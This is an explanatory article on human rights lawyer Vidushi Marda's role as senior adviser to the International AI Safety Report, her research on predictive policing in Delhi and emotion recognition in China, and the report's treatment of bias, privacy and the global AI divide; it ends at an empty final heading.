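# Vidushi Marda as senior adviser to the International AI Safety Report

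## How the report is made and what a senior adviser does

The International AI Safety Report is a recurring review of the scientific evidence on what general-purpose AI can do, what risks it poses, and how companies and governments can manage those risks. The UK government commissioned it, about 30 governments support it, and the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, of the Université de Montréal, chairs it. Vidushi Marda, an Indian human rights lawyer, has been a senior adviser to every edition so far. The Chair appoints experts as senior advisers to advise the report's writers, but they cannot vote on the text or veto it.

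The project dates from the AI Safety Summit that the UK hosted at Bletchley Park in November 2023. In the UK government's *'State of the Science' Report to Understand Capabilities and Risks* (2023), a statement from the summit's last day, ministers announced that the countries present would support an independent report on the most advanced AI, and that the UK had commissioned Bengio, a Turing Award winner, for the work. Three editions have followed. The interim report, Bengio's *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI* (2024), came out in May 2024, in time for a summit in Seoul. Bengio's *International AI Safety Report* (2025), to which 96 experts contributed, came out in January 2025, shortly before a summit in Paris. The 2026 report came out that February, before a summit in India, and Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) say over 100 experts contributed. The team also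 published two shorter Key Updates during 2025.

All of these publications deal only with general-purpose AI, which the 2025 report defines as AI "that can perform a wide variety of tasks". The 2026 report's definition is nearly the same. The definition includes chatbots built on large language models (programs trained on huge amounts of text to produce more of it) but excludes programs that do a single job, such as forecasting where crimes will happen. It therefore leaves out much of the policing and emotion-recognition technology that Marda has studied.

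Marda came to the report from advocacy. An earlier biography, the Social Science Research Council's *Vidushi Marda*, lists her as a senior program officer leading work on machine learning and human rights at ARTICLE 19, an organisation that campaigns for freedom of expression. She later became co-executive director of REAL ML, which Data & Society's profile, *Vidushi Marda*, describes as a nonprofit that turns research on algorithmic accountability into practical interventions. The interim report gives her affiliation as REAL ML, and the reports from 2025 onwards give it as AI Collaborative.

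### The rules of February 2024

The fullest account of how the report works is the UK government's *International Scientific Report on Advanced AI Safety*, a short set of principles and procedures from 1 February 2024. The government's press release of the same day, *International expertise to drive International AI Safety Report*, cited the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, the UN body that reviews climate science, as one of the models for the report.

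Several of the report's principles help explain why a lawyer would be involved. The report must summarise existing literature, stay neutral on policy and make no recommendations. But that literature should include "socio-economic evidence" as well as technical evidence, and the UK government asked for experts with a breadth of views and, where relevant, diverse backgrounds. The report should explain where and why experts disagree. The rules also require openness about contributors' interests.

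The Chair decides the scope of the report and chooses the writing group, the experts who draft it. He also appoints the senior advisers to give the writing group "direction, advice, and support". The drafts go to the Expert Advisory Panel, a separate body whose members are nominated by governments and international organisations. The Panel must meet at least twice for each report, with the Chair presiding. A secretariat collects the Panel's comments and coordinates the resulting edits.

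If Panel members disagree, the Chair and the secretariat try to bring them to a consensus, and if that fails, the Chair decides. The Panel then receives a near-final version. Any member who still objects can have the objection noted in a footnote or an appendix. Bengio used this provision in the interim report, which has a page headed "Differing views".

Senior advisers have nothing comparable. The UK government attached no mechanism to the word "direction", though on a generous reading it allows an adviser to steer a chapter while the writers are still planning it. The rules set no minimum number of meetings between advisers and writers, and they do not require writers to answer an adviser's comments. An adviser who lost an argument about, say, how much space discrimination deserved could not record her dissent in the report. She could try to persuade the writers or the Chair, or presumably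 resign, though the rules do not mention resignation.

Advisers get their names in print and "shared credit as contributors". Marda's formal share is the same in the pages on biological weapons as in the pages on bias, so the credit doesn't show which passages she influenced. The interim report and the 2025 report also carry a disclaimer at the front that the text does not represent the views of "any particular individual in the writing or advisory groups", which partly undercuts the shared credit. The 2026 report softens this slightly to "does not necessarily represent". The Chair has ultimate responsibility for every edition.

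In the interim report, Bengio credited the Panel with "initially shaping the report's scope" and with later comments on the full draft. He thanked the senior advisers together with the writers, as one team. That fits the 2024 rules, which place the advisers beside the writing group and the Panel outside it. It is also a small clue that the people who influenced the choice of topics from outside that team were mostly government nominees.

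### The role in the 2026 report

The UK government wrote these procedures for only the first two publications, which turned out to be the interim report and the 2025 report, and said it should review and update them before any more came out. Read literally, the 2024 procedures did not cover the 2026 report. No revised version seems to be public. The procedures are on the UK government's web page *International AI Safety Report* (2024), whose change log up to July 2025 has only one entry after the first publication, about the list of Panel members.

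Instead, Bengio and colleagues describe the process in half a page of the 2026 report itself. Outside specialists read early drafts of the parts they know about. The writers then assemble a consolidated draft, which goes to the Expert Advisory Panel, the senior advisers, and representatives of industry and civil society. The writers and the Chair consider the comments and adopt them "where appropriate". Bengio and colleagues call the senior advisers a group of "leading international researchers".

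As described, this is a smaller role than the one in the 2024 rules. An adviser who gives direction can affect which questions a chapter covers, while one who reads a consolidated draft mostly corrects, objects and suggests additions, since the structure is already in place. It is hard to know whether the practice changed as much as the description. The 2026 report describes the process only briefly, and writers may also have called individual advisers months earlier. Still, Bengio and colleagues list Daniel Privitera and Sören Mindermann, but not Marda, as "Advisers to the Chair" for the planning phase between February and July 2025. Privitera and Mindermann had led the writing and the scientific work on the 2025 report.

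The 2024 rules also differ slightly from the later reports on who decides the content. The 2024 rules give the Chair the final say on content, including its wording. According to the 2025 and 2026 reports, the experts writing the text together have "full discretion" over it, under the Chair's leadership. The disclaimers keep ultimate responsibility with the Chair, but they do not resolve this difference. It matters little for Marda, because senior advisers do not have the final say in either version.

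### Marda among the other advisers

The contributor lists give little support to the idea that Marda was the only lawyer among computer scientists.

| Edition | Senior advisers | Of whom from law, policy or social science | Marda's affiliation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interim report (May 2024) | 26 | 6 | REAL ML |
| 2025 report (January 2025) | 32 | 8 | AI Collaborative |
| 2026 report (February 2026) | 24 | 7 | AI Collaborative |

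The lists give each adviser's employer but not their discipline, so the third column is based on what these people are known for, and someone else's count could differ by one or two. For example, Susan Leavy of University College Dublin and Clara Neppel of the engineering association IEEE are counted here as technologists, although both also work on policy.

The six in the interim report are Marda; Pierre-Olivier Gourinchas, an economist at the International Monetary Fund; Helen Margetts, a political scientist at Oxford; Alondra Nelson, a sociologist at the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton; Marietje Schaake, a former member of the European Parliament; and Lee Tiedrich, a lawyer then at Duke University. The University of Maryland later employed Tiedrich, and its article *New International AI Safety Update Warns of Rapidly Evolving Risks* describes her as one of the "global policy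 experts" guiding the work. The economist Daron Acemoglu and Jane Munga, who works on technology policy at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, joined for the 2025 report. The 2026 report does not list Gourinchas.

Computer scientists and engineers make up between 70 and 80 per cent of the advisers in every edition, but the original advisers from other fields were more likely to stay. Sixteen people are senior advisers in all three editions, and five of them come from law, policy or social science: Marda, Margetts, Nelson, Schaake and Tiedrich. Ten of the original 26 had left by 2026, and nine of those ten came from the technical side.

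The reports explain some of the departures. In the interim report, Bengio noted that Paul Christiano had contributed before taking a post at the US AI Safety Institute, and Pascale Fung before taking one at Meta. The 2025 report has a similar note about Olubayo Adekanmbi and a company called EqualyzAI. Apparently a move to a government AI body or an AI company could end an adviser's service, which would fit the independence that Bengio had asked the UK government to guarantee. Any such rule was loose, since David Dalrymple advised on both the interim report and the 2025 report while working at the Advanced Research + Invention Agency, a British public funding body. There is no note about Marda's own change of employer between those two editions, and she stayed on. She was also a senior adviser to the last of the interim publications, *Second Key Update* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025),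 which lists 23 advisers, all of whom returned for the 2026 report.

Marda's years inside a human rights organisation, more than her profession, probably set her apart from the rest of the minority, if anything does. According to Data & Society, she took part in advocacy on the EU's AI Act and contributed regularly to United Nations resolutions on privacy and freedom of expression. The Carnegie Endowment's *Vidushi Marda*, a biography from her time as an analyst at its Indian centre, mentions her efforts to bring human rights into the work of the engineering association IEEE and of ICANN, which coordinates internet domain names.

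### Whom she represents

Marda serves as an adviser in an individual capacity, not as India's representative. Governments nominate the members of the Panel, and the panel list in the UK government's *International AI Safety Report*, last updated in July 2025, gives India's nominee as Balaraman Ravindran, a professor at the Indian Institute of Technology Madras. In that list, Australia and the Philippines had yet to name anyone, and the United States had replaced its earlier nominee with another Commerce Department official. The Chair chose Marda, and the 2024 rules make no provision for a government to replace her.

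Marda also does not represent civil society organisations, which give feedback through their own channel. For the interim report, Bengio thanked only five UK-based bodies for comments, including the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies the social effects of data and AI, and the Centre for the Governance of AI. One of the five, the UK AI Safety Institute, was part of the government. For the 2025 report, the secretariat organised a proper review with civil society and industry. The UK government reports that the Chair and the writers considered all the feedback and included it "where needed". The 2025 report names 19 reviewers from civil society and 14 from industry, and the 2026 report names 30 and 18.

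The "civil society" organisations on these lists include policy institutes such as RAND and the Carnegie Endowment; groups that work mainly on severe risks from AI, such as SaferAI and the Centre for Long-Term Resilience; learned societies such as the Royal Society; and university centres for law and technology. The 2026 list also has NASSCOM, the trade association of India's technology industry. The expansion brought in some groups closer to Marda's interests, including Algorithm Audit, a Dutch organisation that examines algorithms for bias, and Digital Futures Lab, an Indian research group. But none of the lists includes an organisation devoted mainly to human rights, such as ARTICLE 19, Amnesty International or Human Rights Watch.

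That absence makes Marda's presence more significant, because she brings experience that the organisational review seems to lack. She is not a delegate, though, since no human rights group chose her, could instruct her or answers for what she advised.

Her current employer also complicates the label "civil society lawyer". The Civic Tech Field Guide's *AI Collaborative* (2025) classes AI Collaborative as a nonprofit or foundation, founded in 2023. InfluenceWatch's *AI Collaborative* profile places it within the Omidyar Group, the philanthropic and investment network of the eBay founder Pierre Omidyar. InfluenceWatch is a conservative site hostile to the organisation, so its profile is a reasonable source on ownership but a poor one on anything else. Together, the two entries suggest that AI Collaborative is a philanthropic initiative, which counts as civil society in the broad sense. However,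 working for a funder is different from working for a campaigning group, and the contributor lists do not give Marda's job there. "Human rights lawyer" is the safer description because it depends on her work, not her employer.

Searches found no public comments by Marda on the report. The role does not appear to require silence, since Susan Leavy, a fellow senior adviser, commented on the report in the Centre for Digital Policy's notice of 19 February 2026, *2026 International AI Safety Report*. Leavy thought the main message was how fast AI capabilities are growing. She added that as people hand over mental tasks to AI and turn to it for company, "we don't really understand the effects and the risks".

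## Marda's research on policing and emotion recognition

Marda's research is the best guide to what she could offer the report's writers. Much of it concerns AI that police forces and other institutions use on people who have little say over its use. The most detailed example is "Data in New Delhi's Predictive Policing System", a 2020 paper she wrote with Shivangi Narayan, then a doctoral student at Jawaharlal Nehru University.

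### Inside the Delhi police

Predictive policing uses past crime data to forecast where crime will happen or who will commit it. Delhi's version is the Crime Mapping, Analytics and Predictive System, or CMAPS. According to SFLC.in's *Tracing The Rise of Predictive Policing in India*, the Delhi police and a research institute of India's space agency began developing it in 2015. The plan was to give every police station in the city live maps of crime hotspots and tools for analysing suspects and patterns of criminal behaviour.

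Marda said in Analytics India Magazine's *In Conversation With Vidushi Marda, Senior Programme Officer at ARTICLE-19* that she and Narayan had hoped to study datasets, models and results. After spending time inside the force, they decided to start earlier, with how staff create and collect the data. Narayan talked to officers and call takers during fieldwork in 2017. The pair closely examined the Digital Mapping Division, which was plotting hotspots by hand, and Marda describes this manual work as the basis for systems like CMAPS. They therefore studied the data and habits that would carry over into CMAPS. They did not test its forecasts, so their work gives no error rate.

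Narayan described much of the process in *Predictive policing and the construction of the criminal*, an article The Polis Project published in the same month as the paper. The process starts with a call to the emergency number, 100, though the police also map First Information Reports, the formal complaints that stations register. Call takers told Narayan that people in "posh areas" do not ring 100 but poor people do, often because they want the police to step into a fight. If that is right, poor neighbourhoods produce more records than rich ones for the same amount of trouble. But this is the call takers' impression, and Narayan gives no count of calls by neighbourhood.

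The call taker then writes down the details and assigns the call to a category of crime, which leaves a lot of room for opinion. Police staff told Narayan that callers exaggerate, for example by always claiming that a lost wallet had a lot of cash in it, and that women who report sexual harassment mostly want to teach men a lesson. Marda adds that the police often judge a crime against a woman by whether she was with a male friend or what she was wearing. Narayan argues that similar preconceptions about slums and immigrant colonies can lead call takers to miscategorize calls from those places.

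Call takers also have to record where the call came from, using a location database that Narayan calls substandard. It works worst for people without standard addresses, particularly in temporary settlements. Narayan does not explain whether the errors exaggerate or hide crime, and they could do either. Staff would create a false hotspot if they put every call from a settlement at one well-known landmark, but they would make the settlement look safer than it is if they dropped the calls they could not place.

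Finally, staff plot the crimes as dots on a digital map. Marda says people in the force decide which offences are worth plotting and which "can be forgotten or negotiated away". The map uses the same colours and icons for rich and poor areas, so it shows how many crimes the police recorded in a place but not why.

Some of Narayan's best evidence concerns how officers interpret the finished map. One policeman blamed "Muslim areas" for Delhi's crime, then brought out maps from previous days on which those areas looked free of crime. He explained that the residents went out to steal in richer areas because they did not want police attention at home. Narayan found that officers treated a map showing little crime in such areas as an aberration but took even a small rise there as confirmation. The policeman's view was not unusual. Scroll.in cites a 2019 survey of 11,834 police personnel in India,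 in which over half of those interviewed said Muslims were more likely to commit crimes.

Marda and Narayan sort the problems into historical, representational and measurement bias. As these terms are usually used, historical bias comes from past discrimination, which in India includes colonial laws that classed whole communities as criminal from birth. Representational bias means that some groups appear in the data too often or too rarely, and measurement bias comes from poor recording, as with the addresses. Marda and Narayan conclude that the errors fall mostly on vulnerable groups, and Narayan writes that crime statistics include more poor residents than rich ones. She sees the same pattern in police registers of "habitual offenders" and "bad characters", which list disproportionate numbers of Dalit men, from castes once treated as untouchable, and Muslim men from slums.

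This is convincing evidence that bias can enter at every step, but weaker evidence about the total effect. Marda also says the police take calls from poor people less seriously than calls from affluent areas, which should keep some crimes in poor neighbourhoods off the map. Without counts, it is hard to know how far the two kinds of error cancel out.

### Whether better data would help

Marda does not think engineers can repair a system like this. When Analytics India Magazine asked her whether governments should ban predictive policing, she answered that "it is not worth pursuing the optimization game in this context". She wants the police to abandon the idea and adopt more thoughtful practices. She reasons that most of the choices behind the data are not technical, so a better model would still depend on what call takers and officers believe.

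In Scroll.in, the technology policy specialists Gaurav Jain and Raghav Chopra are slightly more hopeful. They think audits can reduce bias in the data, although bias in the institution is harder to remove. But audits require access, and SFLC.in reports that there is little or no public information on how the police clean their data or whether they check it for bias and errors.

The best recent case for forecasting crime in Delhi is Sriram, Sinha and Choudhary's *Predictive Hotspot Mapping for Data-driven Crime Prediction* (2026), by two management professors and a retired police officer. They do not cite Marda and Narayan, but they worked with the Delhi police on the same kind of data. Their model uses about 46,000 emergency calls reporting snatching and robbery from October 2019 to March 2021. Each past crime adds to the estimated risk nearby and at similar times of day, with the effect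 fading gradually, and the model sums these effects for each of 36,263 small squares of the city. In tests over 25 weeks, the 20 per cent of Delhi's area that the model rated riskiest accounted for 75 to 80 per cent of the following week's calls.

Sriram and colleagues reasonably answer some of the worries about call data. According to their police sources, fewer than 15 per cent of street-crime calls become formal complaints, so the calls capture much that the complaint records miss. Victims of snatching also tend to ring at once, and a call taker probably has less room for opinion about a stolen necklace than about a family dispute. In one evening forecast, the riskiest 40 per cent of the city's area contained 171 of its 191 metro stations, which suggests that the mapped risk reflects crowds at least as much as poverty.

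But Sriram and colleagues did not check whether the model treats some neighbourhoods unfairly, and their accuracy figures cannot show whether it does. They scored the forecasts against later calls from the same police database. If that database overstates crime in a settlement, a model that repeats the error will score well. They also discarded about 10 per cent of the calls, because the location description was too vague or the coordinates were implausibly far from the police station handling the case. Calls from people without standard addresses, the group Narayan was worried about, seem the most likely to have been discarded.

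Narayan's work also raises concerns about the model's use of tips from patrol officers. Sriram and colleagues want officers to mark places where they expect crime, and the model would combine these tips with the call data. They had no real tips to test, so they took actual crime locations from the week they were forecasting, moved each one by up to a kilometre, and treated the results as tips. The simulated tips were therefore always roughly right. A real officer who blames "Muslim areas" whatever the map shows could introduce that belief into the forecast.

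It is also unclear how much the Delhi police try to predict crime. Scroll.in describes CMAPS as a tool already used to forecast crime, but the head of the police control room told Sriram and colleagues that predictive models were new to the force. The control room places its patrol vans using software called CMap, which shows where calls have been densest over the past year, and district commanders then adjust the list. CMap may be linked to CMAPS, given the similar names, but Sriram and colleagues do not connect them. Marda and Narayan's criticism applies either way, since skewed call records distort maps of past crime as well as forecasts.

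An LSE blog post presents the Delhi study as evidence of a feedback loop, in which heavier policing of a group produces more crime records, which are then used to justify even heavier policing. That loop is probably weaker in Delhi than in cities that forecast from arrests, because Delhi's forecasts use residents' calls to the police on 100, and patrols do not themselves cause those calls.

### Emotion recognition in China

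Marda's other major subject is emotion recognition, software said to infer what people feel from their faces, voices or bodily signals such as heart rate. ARTICLE 19's *Emotional Entanglement* (2021) surveys the Chinese market for this software and lists Marda and Shazeda Ahmed, then a doctoral student at the University of California, Berkeley, as its contacts.

The researchers worked from documents, mostly in Mandarin. They searched two academic databases and a company directory, where they found 19 firms tagged as working on emotion recognition. They chose the eight whose products were for public security, driving or education, then added another 19 that came up in articles about those eight. The evidence is good on what companies sell and promise but weaker on how widely police and schools use the products. ARTICLE 19 also acknowledges that some of the 27 firms may have closed.

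Several firms had close ties to the police. Miaodong, a startup in Guizhou province, said that the accuracy of its interrogation software rose from 50 to 80 per cent after a local police bureau shared recordings of interrogations. Police officers helped another company, Xinktech, label more than 2,000 hours of video. ARTICLE 19 found little evidence of oversight or public consultation. It also found that none of the companies seemed to have immediate plans to export, which makes the danger to other countries less urgent than the report's tone implies.

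ARTICLE 19 calls for a ban on the technology, arguing that it does not work and that it is incompatible with human rights, including privacy, freedom of expression and a suspect's right not to incriminate himself. The products assume that faces reveal inner emotions, and do so in the same way across cultures. According to a review of about 1,000 papers that ARTICLE 19 cites, attempts to read people's internal states from facial movements alone are "at best incomplete". The human rights argument matters more in the long run, because it would still apply if the technology became more accurate. It is least persuasive for cars, where manufacturers bundle emotion recognition with detection of tired drivers. A warning to a driver who keeps yawning seems much easier to defend than a judgement about a suspect's guilt, and a ban would have to distinguish between the two.

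Vendors reply that the technology can prevent violence. A representative of Taigusys, which sells systems for prisons and schools, told the Taipei Times (2021) that the technology could have stopped a security guard who stabbed 41 people in southern China. One attack chosen in hindsight is poor evidence because it doesn't show how many harmless people the system would have flagged. Marda and Jakubowska later made a similar case against emotion recognition in Europe and urged the EU to use its AI Act to stop the market there.

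### Human rights as a standard for AI

Marda set out her general position in Jackson's *Forum Q&A*, an interview about an earlier ARTICLE 19 report on privacy and free expression. She was the report's main author. She argued that technology moves faster than law, so court rulings and fines will always come late, and that society must "make technology respect human rights by design". She wants people to ask "should a given technique be applied? Is it even effective?" before they ask how to improve an AI technique.

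She also wants people to know when an institution is using AI on them. Someone who applies for a loan, for example, should be able to find out if yesterday's activity on Facebook affected the decision. She told Jackson that full transparency is not always possible or even desirable, and that making systems intelligible and open to scrutiny does more for accountability. She said a lack of evidence is a big barrier for civil society, because campaigners can do little about AI in a country until they know how institutions there are using it. Her work on Delhi and China provides some of that evidence.

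### The fit with general-purpose AI

The International AI Safety Report does not cover CMAPS or most of the emotion recognition products that ARTICLE 19 surveyed, however much harm they cause, because they are single-task systems. If the Delhi police replaced a call taker with a chatbot, or asked a chatbot whether a suspect in a video looked nervous, that system would fall within the report's scope, even though residents might face the same discrimination as before.

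Marda does not seem to have written about applying her methods to general-purpose AI, so the rest of this paragraph is inference. Her practice of tracing data back to the people who create it would partly carry over. AI companies pay people to rate chatbots' answers and train the models on the ratings. Like Delhi's call takers, these raters turn personal judgements into data, and a researcher could ask what they take for granted. This would be much harder with the rest of the training text, which comes from millions of strangers whom a researcher could not observe in one place.

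Her attention to how people use a system's output probably transfers best. No test of the map's accuracy would have revealed that a policeman would explain away a quiet neighbourhood. Similarly, a chatbot's benchmark score gives little idea of what a police officer or a welfare official will do with its answer. Researchers can study this in a workplace without access to the model.

Marda's question of whether to use a technology at all is harder to apply to general-purpose AI. The Delhi police could abandon CMAPS and lose only a crime-mapping tool, but a chatbot that is bad at judging suspects may still be good at translation, so people would have to ask it separately for each use. Because the report makes no recommendations, its writers could not adopt her conclusion about predictive policing even if they all agreed with it, but they could use her kind of evidence about who is harmed and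 why technical fixes fall short.

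## Bias, privacy and global inequality in the 2024 and 2025 editions

The 2024 interim report lists bias, privacy and the "global AI divide" as risks, each with its own section, and has another section on methods for making AI fairer. The 2025 report covers the same subjects but includes the fairness methods in the section on bias. The evidence in both editions dates from 2024 or earlier, so it concerns much weaker models than today's.

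Both editions are limited to general-purpose AI, but the writers made an exception for bias, taking much of their evidence from research on single-task systems such as facial recognition, software that predicts reoffending, and healthcare tools that underestimate the needs of patients from racial minorities. In the interim report, they explained that this research had a rich history. Marda's studies of predictive policing in India and emotion recognition would therefore have been eligible as evidence, but neither bias section discusses these subjects.

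### How bias arises

The 2024 interim report defines an AI system's decision as biased if a protected characteristic, such as race or gender, skews it. The 2025 report's broader definition covers systematic errors that favour "certain groups or worldviews", which includes political bias. In one study, a general-purpose AI system gave more conservative answers in languages associated with conservative societies and more liberal answers in languages associated with progressive ones. Political bias is a problem, but it differs from discrimination because the people whose politics a chatbot disfavours are not necessarily poor or powerless.

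The International AI Safety Report traces most bias to training data. Companies train models on digitised books and web pages that are mostly in English and mostly Western. A model therefore learns little about people who leave little digital text, and it tends to repeat the stereotypes about them in that data. Bengio gives the example of a model meant to support expectant mothers in rural Malawi, which would not work as intended if its developers had trained it on data from mothers in urban Canada.

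The 2025 edition lists nine sources of bias, from data collection to user feedback. In one, as with the Delhi call takers, the people who label training data may mark speech from poorer speakers as unprofessional, and developers then build that judgment into the model. The ratings that companies use to improve chatbots can also add bias, depending on who gives them. MMLU, a widely used test for language models, is centred on the United States and contains erroneous questions, so a good score is weak evidence of how well a model will serve people elsewhere.

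Studies of AI in CV screening and news writing found that models often favoured white women's names over Black women's names, although in some cases Black or Hispanic men did worst. Other research found that language models respond differently to African American English than to standard American English, so a model can treat users differently by race even when no one mentions race. A study of seven widely used detectors of AI-written text found that they often misclassified the work of non-native English writers as AI-generated.

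However, Bengio gives no effect sizes for any of these findings. The 2025 report says that automated CV screening can discriminate, but not how often applicants lose interviews as a result. The section on fake content is more specific about who is harmed. It cites a 2019 study which found that 96 per cent of deepfake videos were pornographic, and that all the content on the five most popular sites for such videos targeted women.

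The interim report stated flatly that AI systems tend to compound bias against people who belong to several disadvantaged groups at once. The 2025 report more cautiously called the evidence "nascent and inconclusive", and added that researchers had barely explored the problem for categories such as tribe and caste. Marda had worked on closely related questions in Delhi, so she could have suggested the line about caste, but so could Balaraman Ravindran, India's nominee to the Panel, or any of the writers.

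### Whether engineers can make AI fair

Bengio sorts the technical remedies by when developers apply them. Before training, they can add examples of under-represented groups or mask attributes such as race and gender in the data. During training, they can reward the model for unbiased output. After training, they can use a second program to detect unfair answers and make the model try again. AI companies combine these methods because none is sufficient alone.

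The remedies can also cause new problems. Removing toxic or private material from training data may increase bias by changing which groups appear in it. Google's Gemini generated pictures of women of colour as US senators in the 1800s and of ethnically diverse German soldiers in the Second World War, possibly because Google had tried to ensure diversity without foreseeing requests for historical pictures.

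Bengio also cites mathematical results suggesting that no system can satisfy every reasonable definition of fairness at once. His example in the interim report is COMPAS, software that predicts whether defendants will reoffend, which is biased against African Americans by some measures but not by others.

In an invented example of how this can happen, groups A and B have 100 people each, and 50 people in A and 20 in B will reoffend. A tool catches 80 per cent of the future reoffenders in each group, and 80 per cent of the people it flags in each group do reoffend, so it treats the groups equally by those two measures. It flags 50 people in A and 20 in B. Those flagged include 10 of the 50 people in A who will not reoffend, or 20 per cent, but only 4 of the 80 in B, or 5 per cent. As long as the first two measures are equal for both groups, this gap disappears only if the groups reoffend at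 the same rate or the tool never flags anyone who will not reoffend.

The example assumes the reoffending rates are accurate. In practice, they come from police and court records, which Marda and Narayan's work suggests may overstate crime in group A. Choosing a different definition of fairness would not correct that error.

Other researchers reply that a system can largely meet several definitions at once, and that reducing bias often lowers accuracy only slightly. The two positions are compatible because the theorem rules out only meeting all the definitions perfectly. Bengio reports both without choosing between them.

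The editions differ more in tone than in evidence. In the 2024 interim report, Bengio called bias an unsolved problem. In the summary of the 2025 section, he credits technical methods with "substantial improvements", but in the section itself he says they are unreliable and that robust methods are still at an early stage. He gives no measurements of the improvement, so the less optimistic description seems safer to rely on.

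Bengio wants lawyers, social scientists and marginalised groups to help reduce bias, but admits that this may not settle conflicts between them. Developers still have no agreed way to measure bias or to decide when they have reduced it enough, particularly for small ethnic or religious groups.

### Privacy and the search for someone responsible

The 2025 report defines privacy as the right of a person or group to control how others use their sensitive information and activities. The interim report's definition mentioned only a person's right. Bengio describes three ways general-purpose AI can violate privacy.

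First, models memorise some of their training data, and researchers have reconstructed entire training examples. Many of the people in that data never consented to its use, and some appear only because a friend posted about them on Facebook. Second, companies let chatbots consult personal files or medical records to give better answers, and this information can leak, especially once it leaves the user's device. Third, malicious users can use a model to search for or infer private facts. Removing names is an incomplete defence, since details such as a person's drug habits can often still be inferred from redacted text.

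There was little evidence of actual harm. As of late 2024, no major AI vendor had reported a high-profile leak of user data, and researchers had found no explicit privacy violations that used general-purpose AI. Bengio points out that such violations can stay hidden for a long time and that victims may never learn of them. That is reasonable, but it also means the size of the risk is very hard to measure.

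This classification fits accidents and malicious users better than it fits the institutions Marda has studied. A police force that lawfully uses a chatbot to analyse residents' messages, for example, may leak nothing and intend no harm. The 2025 edition mentions workplace monitoring and lists mass surveillance among the subjects that need more research, but covers both only briefly.

Privacy defences were also weak. According to the interim report, existing techniques can make models much less accurate and are hard to apply to large ones. Developers can train on synthetic data instead of real records, but synthetic data realistic enough to be useful may reveal almost as much.

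Someone who discovers a leak or a biased decision still has to show who caused it. This is difficult because a data supplier, a developer and the company using the model may all have contributed, and developers usually keep their training data and methods secret. In the interim report, Bengio lists this difficulty among the social conditions that make many AI risks worse, along with competition that discourages spending on safety, laws that lag behind the technology, and the difficulty of tracking how people use a model. In the 2025 list, he drops the tracking problem and adds the worry that some AI companies may take excessive risks because governments cannot let them fail.

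### How the global divide arises

Bengio defines the global AI R&D divide as the disparity in AI research and development across regions, and names the rising cost of building general-purpose AI as its main cause. In November 2024, a leading AI chip, the Nvidia H100, cost $20,000 to $30,000. Developers typically train a leading model on thousands or tens of thousands of such chips. Ten thousand would have cost $200 million to $300 million, not counting electricity or staff. The cost of training the most advanced models had grown two- to threefold each year for eight years, and researchers projected it could pass $1 billion by 2027.

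Data centres add to the expense. Google unveiled a $600 million data centre in Nebraska, and Meta invested over $2 billion in one in Oregon. Microsoft announced a $1 billion initiative in Kenya that includes a data centre campus, but Bengio doubts that such projects will do much to narrow the divide.

Skilled people are also concentrated in a few places. The United States has the largest share of elite AI researchers and attracts the most from abroad, and universities in the UK, the US and Canada offer the vast majority of AI courses taught in English. India is a partial exception, since its concentration of AI talent rose by 263 per cent after 2016. That figure is less impressive than it sounds, because the report does not give the starting level and a small base can produce a large percentage increase.

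Money for more basic needs is also short. Bengio cites estimates that a country like Nigeria would have to spend billions of dollars on electricity grids and internet networks. In the interim report, he wrote that OpenAI was reportedly spending $700,000 a day in April 2023 to run a popular AI system.

Poorer countries do supply one important input to AI, the labour of workers who collect, clean and label training data. These workers are often on insecure contracts, and the platforms that hire them move from country to country in search of lower pay. Some have to look at graphic material, which can cause post-traumatic stress. The 2025 edition adds that the work can provide opportunities. Neither edition gives the number of workers or their wages, so it is difficult to judge how the opportunities compare with the harm.

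Researchers who cannot afford to train a large model depend on adapting one that a company elsewhere has released, and such models handle many non-Western languages less accurately. The divide therefore contributes to the bias described above. It also tends to sustain itself, because talented people move to countries that already have an AI industry.

According to the 2025 report, AI research is concentrated in the United States and China. Many rich countries are therefore behind too, and the World Bank classed China as a middle-income country at the time. So Bengio's wording, which suggests a split between rich countries and low- and middle-income ones, isn't quite right.

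The section is least convincing on remedies. In its summary, Bengio says that attempts to close the divide "have not been successful", but he then explains that they need a lot of money and time, and that there is little evidence about their effectiveness. It would be more accurate to say that nobody knows yet whether they work. He identifies a real dilemma. New computers may go unused in a country without enough specialists, while training programmes have not been shown to lead to significant models. Researchers also measure the divide partly by papers in leading English-language journals and conferences, which scientists from poorer countries often cannot afford to publish in or attend.

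### From "AI divide" to "AI R&D divide"

The interim report had already used the phrase "AI R&D divide" once, so the new title in 2025 partly tidied up the terminology, but it also narrowed the subject. In his closing note to the interim report, Bengio had said he wanted the next edition to say more about a divide that keeps people from enjoying AI's benefits equally. The 2025 edition did add more on the divide, but most of it concerned who builds AI.

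The 2025 section dropped several points from the interim report, including the concern that AI systems used worldwide mainly reflect the "values, cultures and goals of large Western corporations". It still discusses the gap between companies and universities, but omits the interim report's figures for 2022, when industry produced 32 significant machine learning models and academia only three. It also adds material on university courses, visa barriers and the lack of proven remedies.

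The 2025 edition still addresses the wider question of who benefits, but in its section on jobs rather than the one on the divide. There, Bengio warns that rich countries may gain first because they have better infrastructure and more office work that AI can speed up. Companies in those countries might also automate work that they now outsource, such as customer service, which would hurt countries that depend on those contracts.

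Training the best models was becoming more expensive, while Bengio describes the cost of using general-purpose AI as falling. But cheap AI does not help someone without electricity or a decent internet connection, and the Interim Report had listed both problems among the obstacles.

### Space given to each risk

The contents pages give a rough idea of how much attention each subject received. The table counts pages from the start of one section to the start of the next, so each figure could be off by about a page.

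| Subject | Interim report | 2025 report |
|---|---|---|
| Bias | 2 | 8 |
| Global AI divide / AI R&D divide | 1 | 4 |
| Privacy | 1 | 5 |
| Cyberattack | 1 | 7 |
| Biological weapons (with chemical weapons in 2025) | 2 | 9 |
| Loss of control | 3 | 10 |

Bias, privacy and global inequality together received about two pages for every three on cyberattack, weapons and loss of control in the 2024 edition, and the ratio was about the same in 2025.

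The result depends on which pages one counts, though. The interim report also had three pages on fairness methods, and with those included, bias grew from five pages to eight while loss of control grew from three to ten. But the interim report also had separate pages on keeping AI systems in line with their developers' intentions, which bear on loss of control. The longest risk section in the 2025 report, at 11 pages, was on the environment, so the writers were willing to give a lot of space to a harm that AI already causes.

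Length is also a poor measure of importance. In the interim report, Bengio describes the risk of losing control of existing systems as negligible and bias as well documented, yet loss of control got more pages. One defence is that a disputed risk takes longer to explain, and that its worst outcome, human extinction, would be far more severe. A critic could answer that governments can act on bias now, and that the writers could have used extra pages on bias to supply the missing effect sizes.

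### Differing views and human rights

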